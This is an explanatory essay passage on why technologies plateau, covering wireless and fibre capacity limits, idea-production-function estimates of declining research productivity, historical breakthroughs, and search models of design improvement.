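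The rest has to come from using the transistors better, and there is a good deal of room for that. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 devotes roughly ten times as many transistors to each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs, mostly for control circuits and flexibility. A more specialised chip could omit some of these extra transistors but would be useful for fewer tasks. Chips also use energy to move data, and fetching one 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic on it.

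## How wireless and fibre capacity kept growing

A good radio link already runs close to its physical ceiling, while chips are still far from theirs. Yet wireless network capacity grew about a million-fold in the half-century after 1957, and optical fibre capacity is still rising.

### The ceiling for one link

In 1948, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a link can carry data almost without errors up to a certain rate, and that no method can do so above it. For a link with random background noise, the highest rate is:

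C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies in use, in hertz), S is the power of the received signal, and N is the power of the noise. Engineers usually give the ratio S/N in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so 20 decibels is a ratio of 100. In simulations of a simple channel, the best error-correcting codes need only about 1 percent more power than Shannon's formula requires.

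A 20-megahertz channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels has a capacity of 20 million × log₂(101), or about 133 megabits per second (Mb/s). The table compares three ways of raising it.

| Change | S/N | Capacity | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 133 Mb/s | 1.0 |
| Ten times the power | 1,000 | 199 Mb/s | 1.5 |
| Twice the bandwidth, same power | 50 | 227 Mb/s | 1.7 |
| Four parallel streams sharing the same power | 25 each | 376 Mb/s | 2.8 |

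Power helps least because it is inside the logarithm. Doubling this channel's capacity through power alone would take 102 times as much. Bandwidth is outside the logarithm, but a wider channel lets in more noise, so doubling the bandwidth at the same power halves S/N. At fixed power, even unlimited bandwidth would raise the capacity only to about 2.9 gigabits per second.

The last row assumes that four antennas send separate streams that don't interfere with one another. Each stream then has a quarter of the power and the full bandwidth, so the total capacity is the same as for one stream with four times the bandwidth. In the ideal case, four receiving antennas also collect four times as much signal as one. *Spectral Efficiency Considerations for 6G* (Boccuzzi, 2025) uses an upper bound that includes this gain and would put the channel at 533 Mb/s.

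Real links come close to the formula. In *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*, Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026) report drive tests in which clusters of 5G cells with 100 megahertz of bandwidth and strong signals operated close to the capacity bound, after allowing for overheads. These networks reserve about a quarter of the time mostly for uploads, and roughly three-fourteenths of the rest goes to control signals. With a small unused margin at the edges of the band, about 58 percent is left for downloaded data.

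Two known improvements to the link itself remain. A 5G transmitter picks each signal from a fixed set of strengths and phases and uses all of them equally often. Using the weaker ones more often saves power, by at most 1.53 decibels in theory and 1.0 to 1.4 in simulations with large sets. A new error-correcting code gains another 0.55 decibels, but only when the decoder has little time. Together, gains of 1.4 and 0.55 decibels would be equivalent to 57 percent more power, which would add about 13 Mb/s, or a tenth, to the capacity of the 20-megahertz channel.

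### Cooper's law

Martin Cooper, who led the Motorola team that built the first handheld mobile phone, estimated how much traffic all the useful radio spectrum could carry over a given area. By his estimate, this capacity had doubled about every 30 months since Guglielmo Marconi's first transmissions in 1895. *Femtocell Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Andrews and Gatherer, 2008) breaks down the gain since 1957. The factors multiply, so the last column converts them into doublings.

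| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cells and shorter distances | 1,600 | 10.6 |
| More spectrum | 25 | 4.6 |
| Narrower channels | 5 | 2.3 |
| Better modulation | 5 | 2.3 |
| All together | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

Twenty doublings at 30 months each take 50 years, which fits the period. Smaller cells account for just over half of the doublings. Better modulation, the way a transmitter encodes bits in a radio wave, accounts for about an eighth and is the only listed factor that clearly improves the link itself.

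These are round numbers from someone in the industry, and they aren't always consistent. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported Cooper's estimate that the next 50 years could improve the use of spectrum "by the trillions", but doubling every 30 months gives a million-fold gain in 50 years and takes a century to reach a trillion-fold.

The reason that smaller cells matter so much is simple. *Design Considerations for a 5G Network Architecture* (2017) writes the capacity of a network as Shannon's formula added up over all its cells and channels:

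C(network) ≈ sum over cells and channels of B × log₂(1 + S/N)

A new cell adds to a network's total capacity, whereas a better code only brings an existing link closer to its Shannon limit. That limit still applied to each link, but total capacity grew as engineers added links, much as wind-turbine makers got more electricity from larger rotors than from more efficient ones.

Later evidence mostly supports Cooper's ranking. In *Are We Approaching the Fundamental Limits of Wireless Network Densification?* (2015), Andrews, Zhang and colleagues say that adding base stations was the most important cause of faster wireless data over several decades. They estimate that 4G carried only about twice as much data per hertz as late 3G, and that the spectrum available for mobile broadband had barely increased since 2000. Jeffrey Andrews also co-wrote the 2008 survey that includes Cooper's split, so the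 two judgments aren't fully independent.

Luo, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *PHY Research Is Sick but Curable*, tested the idea on data from 138 countries and regions. The number of phone towers per subscriber and the amount of spectrum in use explained 41 percent of the differences in mobile download speed. Adding a country's output of telecoms papers or patents raised this to between 45 and 50 percent.

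That is a weak test of what research contributed, because every country can buy equipment based on the same research. A code invented in France speeds up phones in Kenya too, so its effect doesn't show up in a comparison between countries. The regression also doesn't match Cooper's split very well. A country one standard deviation above the average in spectrum was about 8 Mb/s faster, while a country one standard deviation above the average in towers was less than 3 Mb/s faster. This may be partly because the number of towers is a poor measure of the number of cells, since one tower can serve several cells and many small cells have no tower.

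### Smaller cells

A cellular network divides an area into cells, each with its own base station, and reuses the same frequencies in all of them. If an operator halves the width of every cell, it needs four times as many stations, and each station shares the full bandwidth among a quarter as many people. Each person can then get about four times the data rate, as long as S/N stays the same.

In a dense network, most of the "noise" is interference from other cells. Lozano and Heath (2012) explain in *Fundamental Limits of Cooperation* that raising power at every station then stops helping, because it strengthens the interference as much as the signal.

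Moving the stations closer together seems likely to make interference worse, but at first it doesn't. Andrews and colleagues show why with a grid of nine square cells. A phone at a corner of the middle cell is as far from its own station as from three others. Four more stations are √5 times as far away, and the last is 3 times as far. Suppose that power falls with the fourth power of distance, a common assumption for cities. The ratio of signal to interference is then:

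S/I = 1 / (3 + 4/25 + 1/81) ≈ 0.32

The width of the cells cancels out, so a phone at the corner of a cell gets about 0.4 bits per second per hertz, or 8 Mb/s from a 20-megahertz channel, whether the stations are 2 kilometres or 200 metres apart. The operator can keep splitting cells, and each station will work as well as before.

This result depends on how quickly signals fade. At short range, with few buildings in the way, power falls with roughly the square of distance, and sometimes more slowly. There are four times as many stations between 2 and 4 kilometres away as between 1 and 2 kilometres. If power falls with the fourth power of distance, each signal from the outer ring is 16 times weaker, so that ring adds only a quarter as much interference as the inner one. If power falls with the square of distance, each signal is only four times weaker, and the two rings add equal interference.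 As cells shrink, more rings of stations fall within the short range where the square rule applies, so interference grows faster than the signal.

In Andrews and colleagues' model, signal quality starts to fall at about 10 to 20 stations per square kilometre. A city with stations 200 metres apart has 25. Adding more stations can still raise total capacity, but the growth may be slower. If signal power falls with distance d as 1/d^α, with α between 1 and 2, capacity grows with the number of stations to the power 2 − 2/α. For α = 1.5, doubling the number of stations multiplies capacity by about 1.6.

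The model is pessimistic in several ways. It assumes that every station transmits all the time, although a very small cell often has nobody to serve. It also leaves out every technique for suppressing interference, as well as walls, which block interference more than they block the nearest station's signal. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this and write that, in practice, adding stations had increased throughput in nearly all cases.

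Cost has probably limited wireless capacity more than interference has. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an estimate that a large outdoor cell cost $60,000 a year to run, compared with $200 for a femtocell, a small base station that customers install at home and connect to their own broadband. They simulated 100 people sharing either one large cell or 50 femtocells. The femtocells raised the median total throughput by nearly 250 bits per second per hertz, even though the researchers favoured the large cell by letting it serve only the 20 people with the strongest signals.

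Femtocells also show the limit of cell splitting. Each serves one to four people, and once everyone has their own station, adding more no longer reduces sharing. Operators have also looked for savings by sharing equipment with competitors. Fezeu (2026), in *Spectrum & RAN Sharing*, measured commercial 5G networks in Spain whose operators pool sites, radio equipment and licensed spectrum to reduce the cost of building and running them.

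More spectrum is available at high frequencies, but using it requires more sites. Signals above about 15 gigahertz pass poorly through most walls, and transmitters have to concentrate them into narrow beams that are hard to keep pointed at a moving phone. The plans for 6G therefore include channels at a lower frequency, around 7 gigahertz. These would be up to 400 megahertz wide, four times as wide as the 5G channels that Shafi and colleagues measured. Widening the channel that much at the same total power would raise the capacity of a link with an S/N of 20 decibels by a factor of 2.8.

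### Multiple antennas

Several antennas at each end can turn one radio channel into several, a technique called MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output). For example, a station might send four different streams from four antennas at the same time on the same frequency. The signals bounce off walls and cars, so each of the phone's four antennas receives a different mixture of the streams. The transmitter also sends predetermined signals called pilots, which the phone compares with what it receives to calculate how the channel mixes the streams. The phone can then recover the four streams by solving four equations with four unknowns.

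This only works if the four mixtures are different enough. When there are few reflections, the equations are nearly the same and the phone can separate only one or two streams. Boccuzzi, using figures close to measurements in commercial networks, assumes that a link with four antennas at each end supports four streams 40 percent of the time and two the rest of the time, for an average of 2.8. Shafi and colleagues found that three streams were much more common than four even where signals were strong.

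By serving several phones at once, a base station can send more streams in total than any one phone has antennas. It adjusts the signals from its own antennas, often 64 of them, so that each phone's stream adds up at that phone and cancels out at the others. In the commercial 5G measurements that Boccuzzi reports, one user got 9.27 bits per second per hertz, while a group of users served together got 29.6.

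The station has to know the channel to each phone before it transmits so that it can cancel signals in the right places. In 5G networks that use one frequency for both uploads and downloads, the channel is the same in both directions, so the phones send pilots and the station measures them with all its antennas at once. The number of pilots needed grows with the number of streams to the phones, not the number of antennas at the station, which makes very large antenna arrays practical.

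But the channel changes as people move, so there is only so much time for pilots. If it stays steady for 200 symbols (a symbol is one signal in the sequence a transmitter sends) and each stream needs one pilot symbol, then K streams carry this many times the data of one stream:

K × (1 − K/200)

Ten streams carry 9.5 times as much and 50 carry 37.5 times. The total peaks at 50 times with 100 streams, and 150 streams carry no more than 50. Real systems run into problems with fewer streams because neighbouring cells reuse the same pilots, which distorts the measurements, and pilots from phones at the edge of a cell arrive weak.

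Shafi and colleagues simulated how much of the gain remains after such losses. Their network had 57 city cells with 20 megahertz of bandwidth, 64 antenna connections at each station and four at each phone. The table gives the throughput for phones with good reception, summed over the phones that a station serves at the same time.

| Arrangement | Throughput | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One antenna at each end | 36 Mb/s | 1.0 |
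| Up to four streams to one phone | 78 Mb/s | 2.2 |
| Up to 12 streams to several phones | 120 Mb/s | 3.3 |
| Several phones, three cooperating sets of antennas | 150 Mb/s | 4.2 |

Four streams gave 2.2 times the throughput, short of the ideal four times. Serving several phones gave an even smaller gain, but the simulated traffic was light, with an average of only 1.25 phones active at once, so a busy cell would probably gain more.

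The last row comes from cooperation, in which different transmitters coordinate their signals so that transmissions that would have interfered add to the signal instead. Boccuzzi calculated the effect for nine stations 200 metres apart with one antenna each. Without cooperation, 90 percent of locations got at least 0.79 bits per second per hertz. With all nine stations serving the same phone, each at a ninth of its normal power, that rose to 2.47. The rate reached by the best 10 percent of locations rose only from 6.16 to 6.83, because phones close to a station already had little interference.

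However, nine stations without cooperation could have served nine phones in that time. Cooperation is therefore useful mainly if the stations also serve many phones at once, which requires fast fibre connections, very precise timing and knowledge of every channel involved. Lozano and Heath argue that even perfect connections between stations would leave a ceiling that no amount of transmitter power can raise. Pilots limit how many stations can cooperate, and the stations outside the group still interfere.

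Better ways of learning the channel are therefore worth more than better codes. Shafi and colleagues report a simulation in which a conventional receiver needed about twice as much power as one with perfect knowledge of the channel. A neural network that learned to receive without pilots, paired with a learned set of transmitter signals, needed only 5 percent more power than the receiver with perfect knowledge. It is still uncertain how well such a network works in places unlike its training data. Shafi and colleagues, most of whom work for Samsung, Qualcomm, Nokia or Nvidia, expect the largest remaining gains to come from more antennas and cooperating sites. The 6G baseline mostly reuses 5G's coding and modulation methods.

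### Optical fibre

Shannon's formula also applies to light in a glass fibre, with one complication. On a radio link with no interference, more power always adds a little capacity. In glass, strong light slightly changes the speed at which light travels, which distorts the signal and its neighbours at other wavelengths. This distortion grows with the cube of the power P, so the ratio of signal to noise is:

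S/N = P / (A + cP³)

The signal-to-noise ratio of a long fibre link is roughly P/(A + cP³), where P is the signal power, A is the noise from the amplifiers along the route, and c depends on the fibre and the distance. The ratio peaks when the distortion, cP³, is half as strong as the amplifier noise. Doubling the power from there lowers the ratio by 40 percent.

So for a given distance, glass fibre has a best signal power and a maximum number of bits per second per hertz. This maximum is a method limit because it depends on assumptions that engineers can change. The formula treats distortion as random noise, although a receiver can calculate and undo part of it. It also assumes that the light travels through glass.

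The simplest way to get more capacity from a fibre already in the ground is to use more wavelengths. Long-distance systems have traditionally used the C-band, a range about 4 to 5 terahertz wide in which amplifiers work well and glass absorbs little light. *133-Tbps 1040-km (13×80 km) Lumped-Amplified Transmission Over 22 THz in S-to-U-Band* (2025) describes an experiment that used 22 terahertz of bandwidth in standard fibre to send 133 terabits per second (Tb/s) over 1,040 kilometres, or about 6 bits per second per hertz. Other experiments have used more than 42 terahertz and exceeded 400 Tb/s. According to *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission* (2026), this nearly exhausts the range in which conventional fibre loses little light, so engineers can't widen the band much further.

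Hollow-core fibre changes the other assumption by guiding light through a gas-filled channel, where distortion is very weak. It can also lose less light than glass. *Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission* (2026) cites a measured loss of 0.052 decibels per kilometre, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary fibre. At those rates, 38 percent of the light would remain after 80 kilometres of hollow-core fibre, compared with 2.5 percent in glass. The hollow core also scatters so little light backwards that the same wavelengths can carry data in both directions. The 2026 experiment did this over 60 kilometres and estimated a total capacity of 850 Tb/s, of which the team decoded 797 Tb/s.

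Adding cores has raised capacity more than either of these. A fibre with several cores has several paths for light, just as a network with more cells has more radio links. *389.3-Tb/s 1017-km C-band Transmission over Field-Installed 12-Coupled-Core Fiber Cable* (2025) reports a test on an installed cable with 12 cores per fibre. Each core contributed about 32 Tb/s, using only the C-band. The cores are so close together that light leaks between them, and the receiver separates the streams as a phone with several antennas does.

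*Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) reports the largest figure, an estimated capacity of 25,240 Tb/s in a fibre with 19 ring-shaped cores, each carrying several patterns of light at once. An earlier experiment with 38 cores and three patterns in each reached 10,660 Tb/s. The newer result is about 102 bits per second per hertz for each core, and a single stream would need a signal 5 × 10³⁰ times as strong as the noise to match it.

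Extra cores and hollow cores both require operators to lay new cable. Wider bands work on existing fibre, but they need new amplifiers along the whole route.

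## Why progress slows: physical ceilings or exhausted ideas

Shannon's limit explains why a single radio link has almost stopped getting faster, but most slowdowns are harder to explain. Slowdowns have four main explanations, and several can apply to one technology at once.

Progress may slow because the best designs are close to a physical ceiling, which leaves little improvement to find. It may also slow far from the ceiling through fishing out, where people find the easier ideas first and each further gain takes more work. Researchers may also face a growing burden of knowledge, because they have to learn what others discovered before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting older at their first patent and research teams were getting bigger. Or people may put in less effort after demand or interest falls, as in the self-fulfilling plateaus of the disk-drive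 industry.

The table gives what we should expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | If effort doubles | If a new method appears | If engineers turn to another metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ceiling | Small gains that shrink toward zero | The new method meets the same ceiling | Fast progress if the new metric is far from its own ceiling |
| Fishing out | Faster progress for a while | Fast progress, because the ideas are fresh | Fast progress if few people have worked on it |
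| Burden of knowledge | Faster progress after a delay for training | Fast progress if newcomers can skip the old knowledge | Little change if the work needs the same expertise |
| Reduced effort | The old rate of progress returns | Progress only if the method attracts new money | Progress if customers will pay for it |

Doubling the effort is the best way to test whether progress slowed because effort fell. Trying a new method is the best test for a physical ceiling. If the method passes the old plateau, the plateau was not a physical ceiling, but if no method passes it, the ceiling may be real or people may not have found the right method yet. Changing the metric is the least informative test, because progress on a neglected metric fits almost any explanation.

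### The idea production function

Bloom and colleagues describe fishing out with an idea production function, a formula for how fast research improves a technology:

growth rate = a × S × A^(−b)

S is research effort, A is the level of performance reached so far, and a is a constant. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives research productivity, a × A^(−b). The exponent b measures how quickly improvement gets harder. Each time performance doubles, research productivity falls by a factor of 2^b.

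Suppose 100 researchers improve a metric by 10 percent a year, and b is 1. Once performance has doubled, the same 100 people improve it by only 5 percent a year, and getting back to 10 percent takes 200 people. The table repeats this calculation with some of Bloom and colleagues' estimates of b.

| Case | b | Researchers needed after performance doubles (starting from 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 115 |
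| Cotton yields, seed research only | 2.5 | 566 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 1,056 |
| Corn yields, seed and crop-protection research | 4.5 | 2,263 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 7.2 | about 14,700 |

Chips have the lowest b in the study, but their research productivity still fell 18-fold because they improved so much. They went through about 21 doublings, each of which made the next slightly harder. Steady growth requires effort to grow b times as fast as performance. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35 percent a year, so effort had to grow by about 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry kept paying for the extra research because so many other industries wanted better chips.

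The value of b also depends on the metric. If we counted transistors along a line instead of over an area, each doubling of the old metric would be a 1.41-fold gain on the new one. Research productivity would fall just as much, so b would be 0.4 instead of 0.2.

When b is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to performance every year. Its yearly gains grow if b is below 1 and shrink if b is above 1. So the absolute gain per researcher rose for chips and fell for corn.

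A high b is not evidence of a ceiling, because the formula doesn't contain one. At a b of 4.5, each doubling of cumulative effort eventually adds about 17 percent to performance, no matter how many doublings came before. On a logistic curve, b changes along the way. The logistic's proportional gain per unit of effort is k(1 − P/L), and working out how fast it falls as P rises gives:

b = P / (L − P)

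This is 1 at half the ceiling, 9 at 90 percent of it and 99 at 99 percent. So if b stays roughly constant as performance rises, that points to fishing out, while a steep climb points to a ceiling. Few technologies have good enough records of effort to show how b changes, and Bloom and colleagues estimate a single average b for each case.

### Crops, medicines and firms

Crops are a good test case because a bushel of corn is much the same product today as it was fifty years ago. Average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues compared this growth with research spending, first on seeds alone and then on seeds and crop protection, such as pesticides.

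| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, seeds only | Fall in research productivity | Rise in effort, seeds and protection | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | none (it rose) |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

Fishing out is a better explanation for corn than a physical ceiling. On a logistic curve, a b of 4.5 would put corn's yield at about 82 percent of its ceiling. But American farms average well under 200 bushels an acre, while winners of the National Corn Growers Association's yield contest have harvested more than 600. Ordinary fields may never match the contest plots, which get unusual amounts of water, fertiliser and attention, but the physical ceiling must still be more than three times the average yield.

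Some of the missing progress may be in other metrics. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, notes that much crop research aims to cut pesticide use or protect plants from drought, which adds little to yields in a good year. But this would fully explain the decline in corn research productivity only if the share of research devoted to yields had fallen by 83 to 95 percent. The review also shows how much the choice of metric matters. Between 1963 and 2020, Iowa's corn yields per acre more than doubled because farmers planted more than twice as many plants, while the grain produced by each plant stayed about the same.

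In medicine, Bloom and colleagues first counted new drugs approved in the United States. The yearly number showed little trend between 1970 and 2014, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall over the whole period. A physical ceiling doesn't easily explain this recovery.

Bloom and colleagues then compared the years of life patients gained with the number of published clinical trials on each disease. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per cancer trial fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people to just over one. Measured by trials, research productivity fell 23-fold for breast cancer between 1975 and 2006 and 25-fold for heart disease between 1968 and 2011. Heart disease and cancer were still the two leading causes of death, so progress did not slow because the diseases had nearly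 disappeared. Trials are a rough measure of effort, though, and when they counted all publications on cancer instead, productivity fell only 1.2-fold.

The productivity of cancer research, measured in years of life saved per trial, also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. On Foster's S-curve, the gain from each unit of effort rises and falls in the same way.

Bloom and colleagues' evidence from firms covers more industries but is weaker. They used sales growth as a proxy for new ideas and followed 469 listed American firms across three decades. Research effort rose 3.8-fold, and growth per unit of effort fell 9.2-fold. Sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When they included those cases and counted shrinking sales as 1 percent growth, growth per unit of effort still fell 7.9-fold. *Innovation gets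 (mostly) harder* reports that other economists found similar falls among firms in Germany and steeper ones in China.

The cases clearly favour fishing out over physical ceilings, but they don't distinguish it from the burden of knowledge, since both reduce how much each researcher contributes. Other causes may contribute, such as firms spending more to protect their market position or governments funding too little basic research. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that as research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, which lowers average productivity only temporarily.

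### Barriers and breakthroughs

Fishing out doesn't explain why progress sometimes speeds up again. Ayres compares research to the settlement of new land. Researchers rush into a new territory, and the returns on their work rise at first as they build up shared knowledge and tools, then fall as they use up the best ideas. Progress stays slow until a breakthrough overcomes some barrier and opens another territory.

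Steelmaking is his clearest example. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100 °C, but turning the resulting brittle iron into large amounts of steel takes more than 1,540 °C, which furnaces could not reach. In the 1850s Henry Bessemer blew air through molten iron, and the burning carbon supplied the missing heat. Going from 1,300 to 1,350 °C had been worth little, because furnaces still could not make steel in large amounts. Going from 1,500 to 1,550 °C made cheap steel possible, and with it skyscrapers and mass-produced cars, but the next 50 degrees mattered much less.

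Ayres takes his best figures from Foster's study of tyre cords, the fibres that strengthen tyres. The first $60 million of research on rayon cords raised performance by 800 percent. The next $15 million raised it by 25 percent, and the last $25 million by 5 percent. Each $1 million improved performance by an average of 3.7 percent, compounded, in the first period, 1.5 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the last. By then, nylon had already overtaken rayon, and polyester was improving rapidly. Rayon's plateau was therefore a method limit or a case of fishing out, not a physical ceiling for tyre cords.

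Petroleum refining fits the account less neatly. In 1913 a new way of breaking heavy oil into gasoline doubled the yield from each barrel, for $92,000 of research. Major new processes in 1922, the late 1930s and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved the result by 22, 35 and 25 percent. A percentage point of improvement cost less than $1,000 in 1913, about $300,000 in 1922 and the late 1930s, and nearly $600,000 in 1942. The cost per point rose more than 300-fold between the first two processes but only about doubled after that, so the dramatic rise Ayres describes came almost entirely in one jump. By 1987 the best refineries turned about 75 percent of a barrel into gasoline. Since a barrel of oil can't yield much more than a barrel of gasoline, a physical ceiling probably contributed to the later slowdown.

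Ayres thought that technologies such as steam engines and water turbines had slowed because their last major breakthroughs were decades old. He suspected that the barrier in most cases was the strength of materials, especially at high temperatures. He also described how success can reduce effort, because a mature industry buys expensive equipment that makes only one product and then avoids any improvement that would force it to scrap the equipment.

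It is hard to predict how long a barrier will last. In 1987 Ayres wrote that progress in computer chess had slowed and that nobody was still predicting when computers would match the best humans. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Much faster chips helped, which fits Ayres's view that breakthroughs often come from another field.

### Fewer ideas or less growth

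Bloom and colleagues measure growth and infer from it how many ideas researchers had. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues object to this inference in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first released in 2025). They argue that researchers might have as many ideas as ever while something else, such as regulation or weaker competition, keeps the ideas from raising output. They also point out that a formula with a separate b for each industry and period can fit any record.

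One study used patents as a direct measure of ideas and linked them to US Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. At the start of the period, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research obtained about 2.6 percent more patents. By the end, it obtained about 4.8 percent more.

More patents would mean little if patents had become more trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, which are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on this research. The essay also reports that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. This is some contrary evidence, but the essay interprets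 it as a sign that markets reward good ideas less than they used to.

The connection between patents and growth did not weaken either. In the late 1970s, a firm whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster over five years also had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The decline after the early 1990s was in the growth that patents, firm size and age did not account for.

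Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reached a similar conclusion about manufacturers in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They found that the return on research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but rivals' research also became more effective, so each innovation added to productivity for a shorter time before becoming obsolete.

Both sides could be right, because they count different things. Suppose a firm always gets one patent for every $1 million of research. Increasing its stock of patents by 10 percent costs $10 million when it owns 100 patents and $100 million when it owns 1,000. Each patent is as easy to obtain as before, but exponential growth gets harder to sustain, which is the point Bloom and colleagues make. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a higher flow of patents doesn't guarantee a higher growth rate. They add that the total stock of US patents has been growing faster, which is hard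 to reconcile with a steady exhaustion of ideas.

This evidence has limited bearing on lamps, turbines and chips. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, so the later results mostly describe other industries. A gas plant's record efficiency also doesn't depend on whether more plants like it are sold. Poorly working markets can explain why good products spread slowly, or why average crop yields lag behind those of the best seeds, but they affect a record only by reducing the effort that goes into it.

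The dispute matters more for what better designers could do for the whole economy. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that, if Bloom and colleagues are right, growth needs more and better researchers, which AI might supply. If something else limits growth, extra researchers would help less. Goldschlag works for the group, so its paper isn't independent support for Fort and colleagues' findings.

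### Which explanation fits each technology

Fluorescent tubes and LEDs surpassed the efficacy of filament bulbs, which showed that filament bulbs had plateaued at the limit of their method. White LEDs with phosphors are now approaching a method limit too, and cuts in research funding have probably also slowed their progress. A physical ceiling isn't the main cause of the slowdown yet, but it leaves room for less than one more doubling of efficacy.

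Turbines are the strongest evidence that physical limits slow progress. The best gas plants are already close to the efficiency of an ideal plant that takes in heat the same way, and the melting point of their blades is a barrier of the kind Ayres describes. We lack figures for research effort on gas turbines, so we can't rule out that manufacturers have cut back. In wind turbines, rotor efficiency improved slowly while engineers got far more electricity from each turbine by building larger machines. They clearly had not run out of ideas or money, so the Betz limit is the most likely reason that efficiency gains slowed.

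The fishing-out explanation fits transistors well until 2014, since the industry kept up a steady rate of progress by greatly increasing its effort. The slowdown since then is too abrupt for the same formula to explain. Even if effort stays constant, TSMC's roadmap implies an almost sixfold fall in research productivity. With b at 0.2, a fall that large would take about 13 further doublings, but even the old pace would produce only seven or eight between 2014 and 2029. The comparison is rough, because the old pace measures transistors per chip rather than density. But b has almost certainly risen, as it would near a physical limit.

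Progress in chips has slowed because the method of shrinking flat circuits is running into its limit, and rising factory costs probably slow it too. A physical ceiling on energy efficiency can't explain the slowdown, because chips still use far more energy than the physical minimum.

Single radio links pass every test for a physical ceiling. More work on codes brings only small gains, new codes approach the same limit as old ones, and progress was fast on a different metric, the capacity of the whole network. Glass fibre's limit is specific to that method, and hollow-core fibre could exceed it.

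### What better search can change

If progress has slowed because of fishing out, a better designer can speed it up again. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on the Progress Forum, makes the point that ideas get harder to find while people also get better at finding them, and growth depends on the balance. Suppose a designer searches ten times as well as today's teams, which raises a tenfold. With the same effort, progress is ten times as fast at first. It falls back to today's rate once performance has grown by a factor of:

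10^(1/b)

For corn, with a b of 4.5, this is a 1.7-fold improvement. For chips, with a b of 0.2, it is 100,000-fold.

Better search can't move a physical ceiling. On a logistic curve, a designer ten times as productive would go from 90 to 99 percent of the ceiling in a tenth of the time, but then only 1 percent would be left. Physics also rules out the 100,000-fold gain for chips. Transistors packed that much more densely would be 316 times closer together in each direction. Neighbouring gates, now about 48 nanometres apart, would be 0.15 nanometres apart, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon. Engineers could get part of the gain by stacking transistors in layers, but each layer would face the same limit.

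## Search models of technological improvement

Bloom and colleagues' exponent b measures how much harder each improvement gets, and search models offer an explanation of why. They treat design as trying alternatives and keeping the best one, and progress in them slows even when nobody loses interest and no physical ceiling is near. In these models, a superhuman designer could try more designs, choose better ones to try, or change the product so that its parts depend less on one another.

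### Keeping the best of many trials

Suppose a factory tries new production methods at random and adopts one only if it is cheaper than the current method. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, used this idea to explain Wright's law, the fall in cost with cumulative output. If every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected lowest cost after n trials is:

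lowest cost = 1/(n + 1)

If each trial draws a cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the expected lowest cost after n trials is 1/(n + 1). The n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the lowest cost is the length of the first gap. The expected lowest cost is 0.1 after 9 trials, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999, so halving it takes about twice as many trials in total.

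McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) separate two effects in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. A successful trial halves the cost on average, however low the cost already is. But successes become rarer as the cost falls, because a new trial beats the best cost so far, c, with probability c. At a cost of 0.01, only one trial in a hundred succeeds.

In Muth's model, progress slows even though there is no ceiling, since costs can get as close to zero as we like. Output per dollar rises by about the same absolute amount with each trial, which corresponds to a b of 1. The search slows much more if the metric has a maximum. If a random engine design is equally likely to have any efficiency from 0 to 100 percent, the best one reaches, on average, 90 percent after 9 trials, 99 percent after 99 and 99.9 percent after 999. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore takes ten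 times as many trials as going from 90 to 99 percent, while on a logistic curve the two steps take about the same effort.

A designer who ran trials ten times as fast would have about a tenth of the cost at any given date, but would face the same slowdown. Cheaper trials would also make it worthwhile to keep searching for longer. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) shows that a firm should stop once the expected gain from another trial falls below that trial's price.

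In Muth's factory, the expected saving from one trial is c²/2 times the original cost. Suppose the original method cost $1 billion a year, a trial costs $1 million, and the firm counts one year of savings. The firm should stop when c falls to about 0.045, or to about 0.0045 if a trial costs $10,000. Costs would level off in both cases, and the price of a trial would determine the level.

### How rare the better designs are

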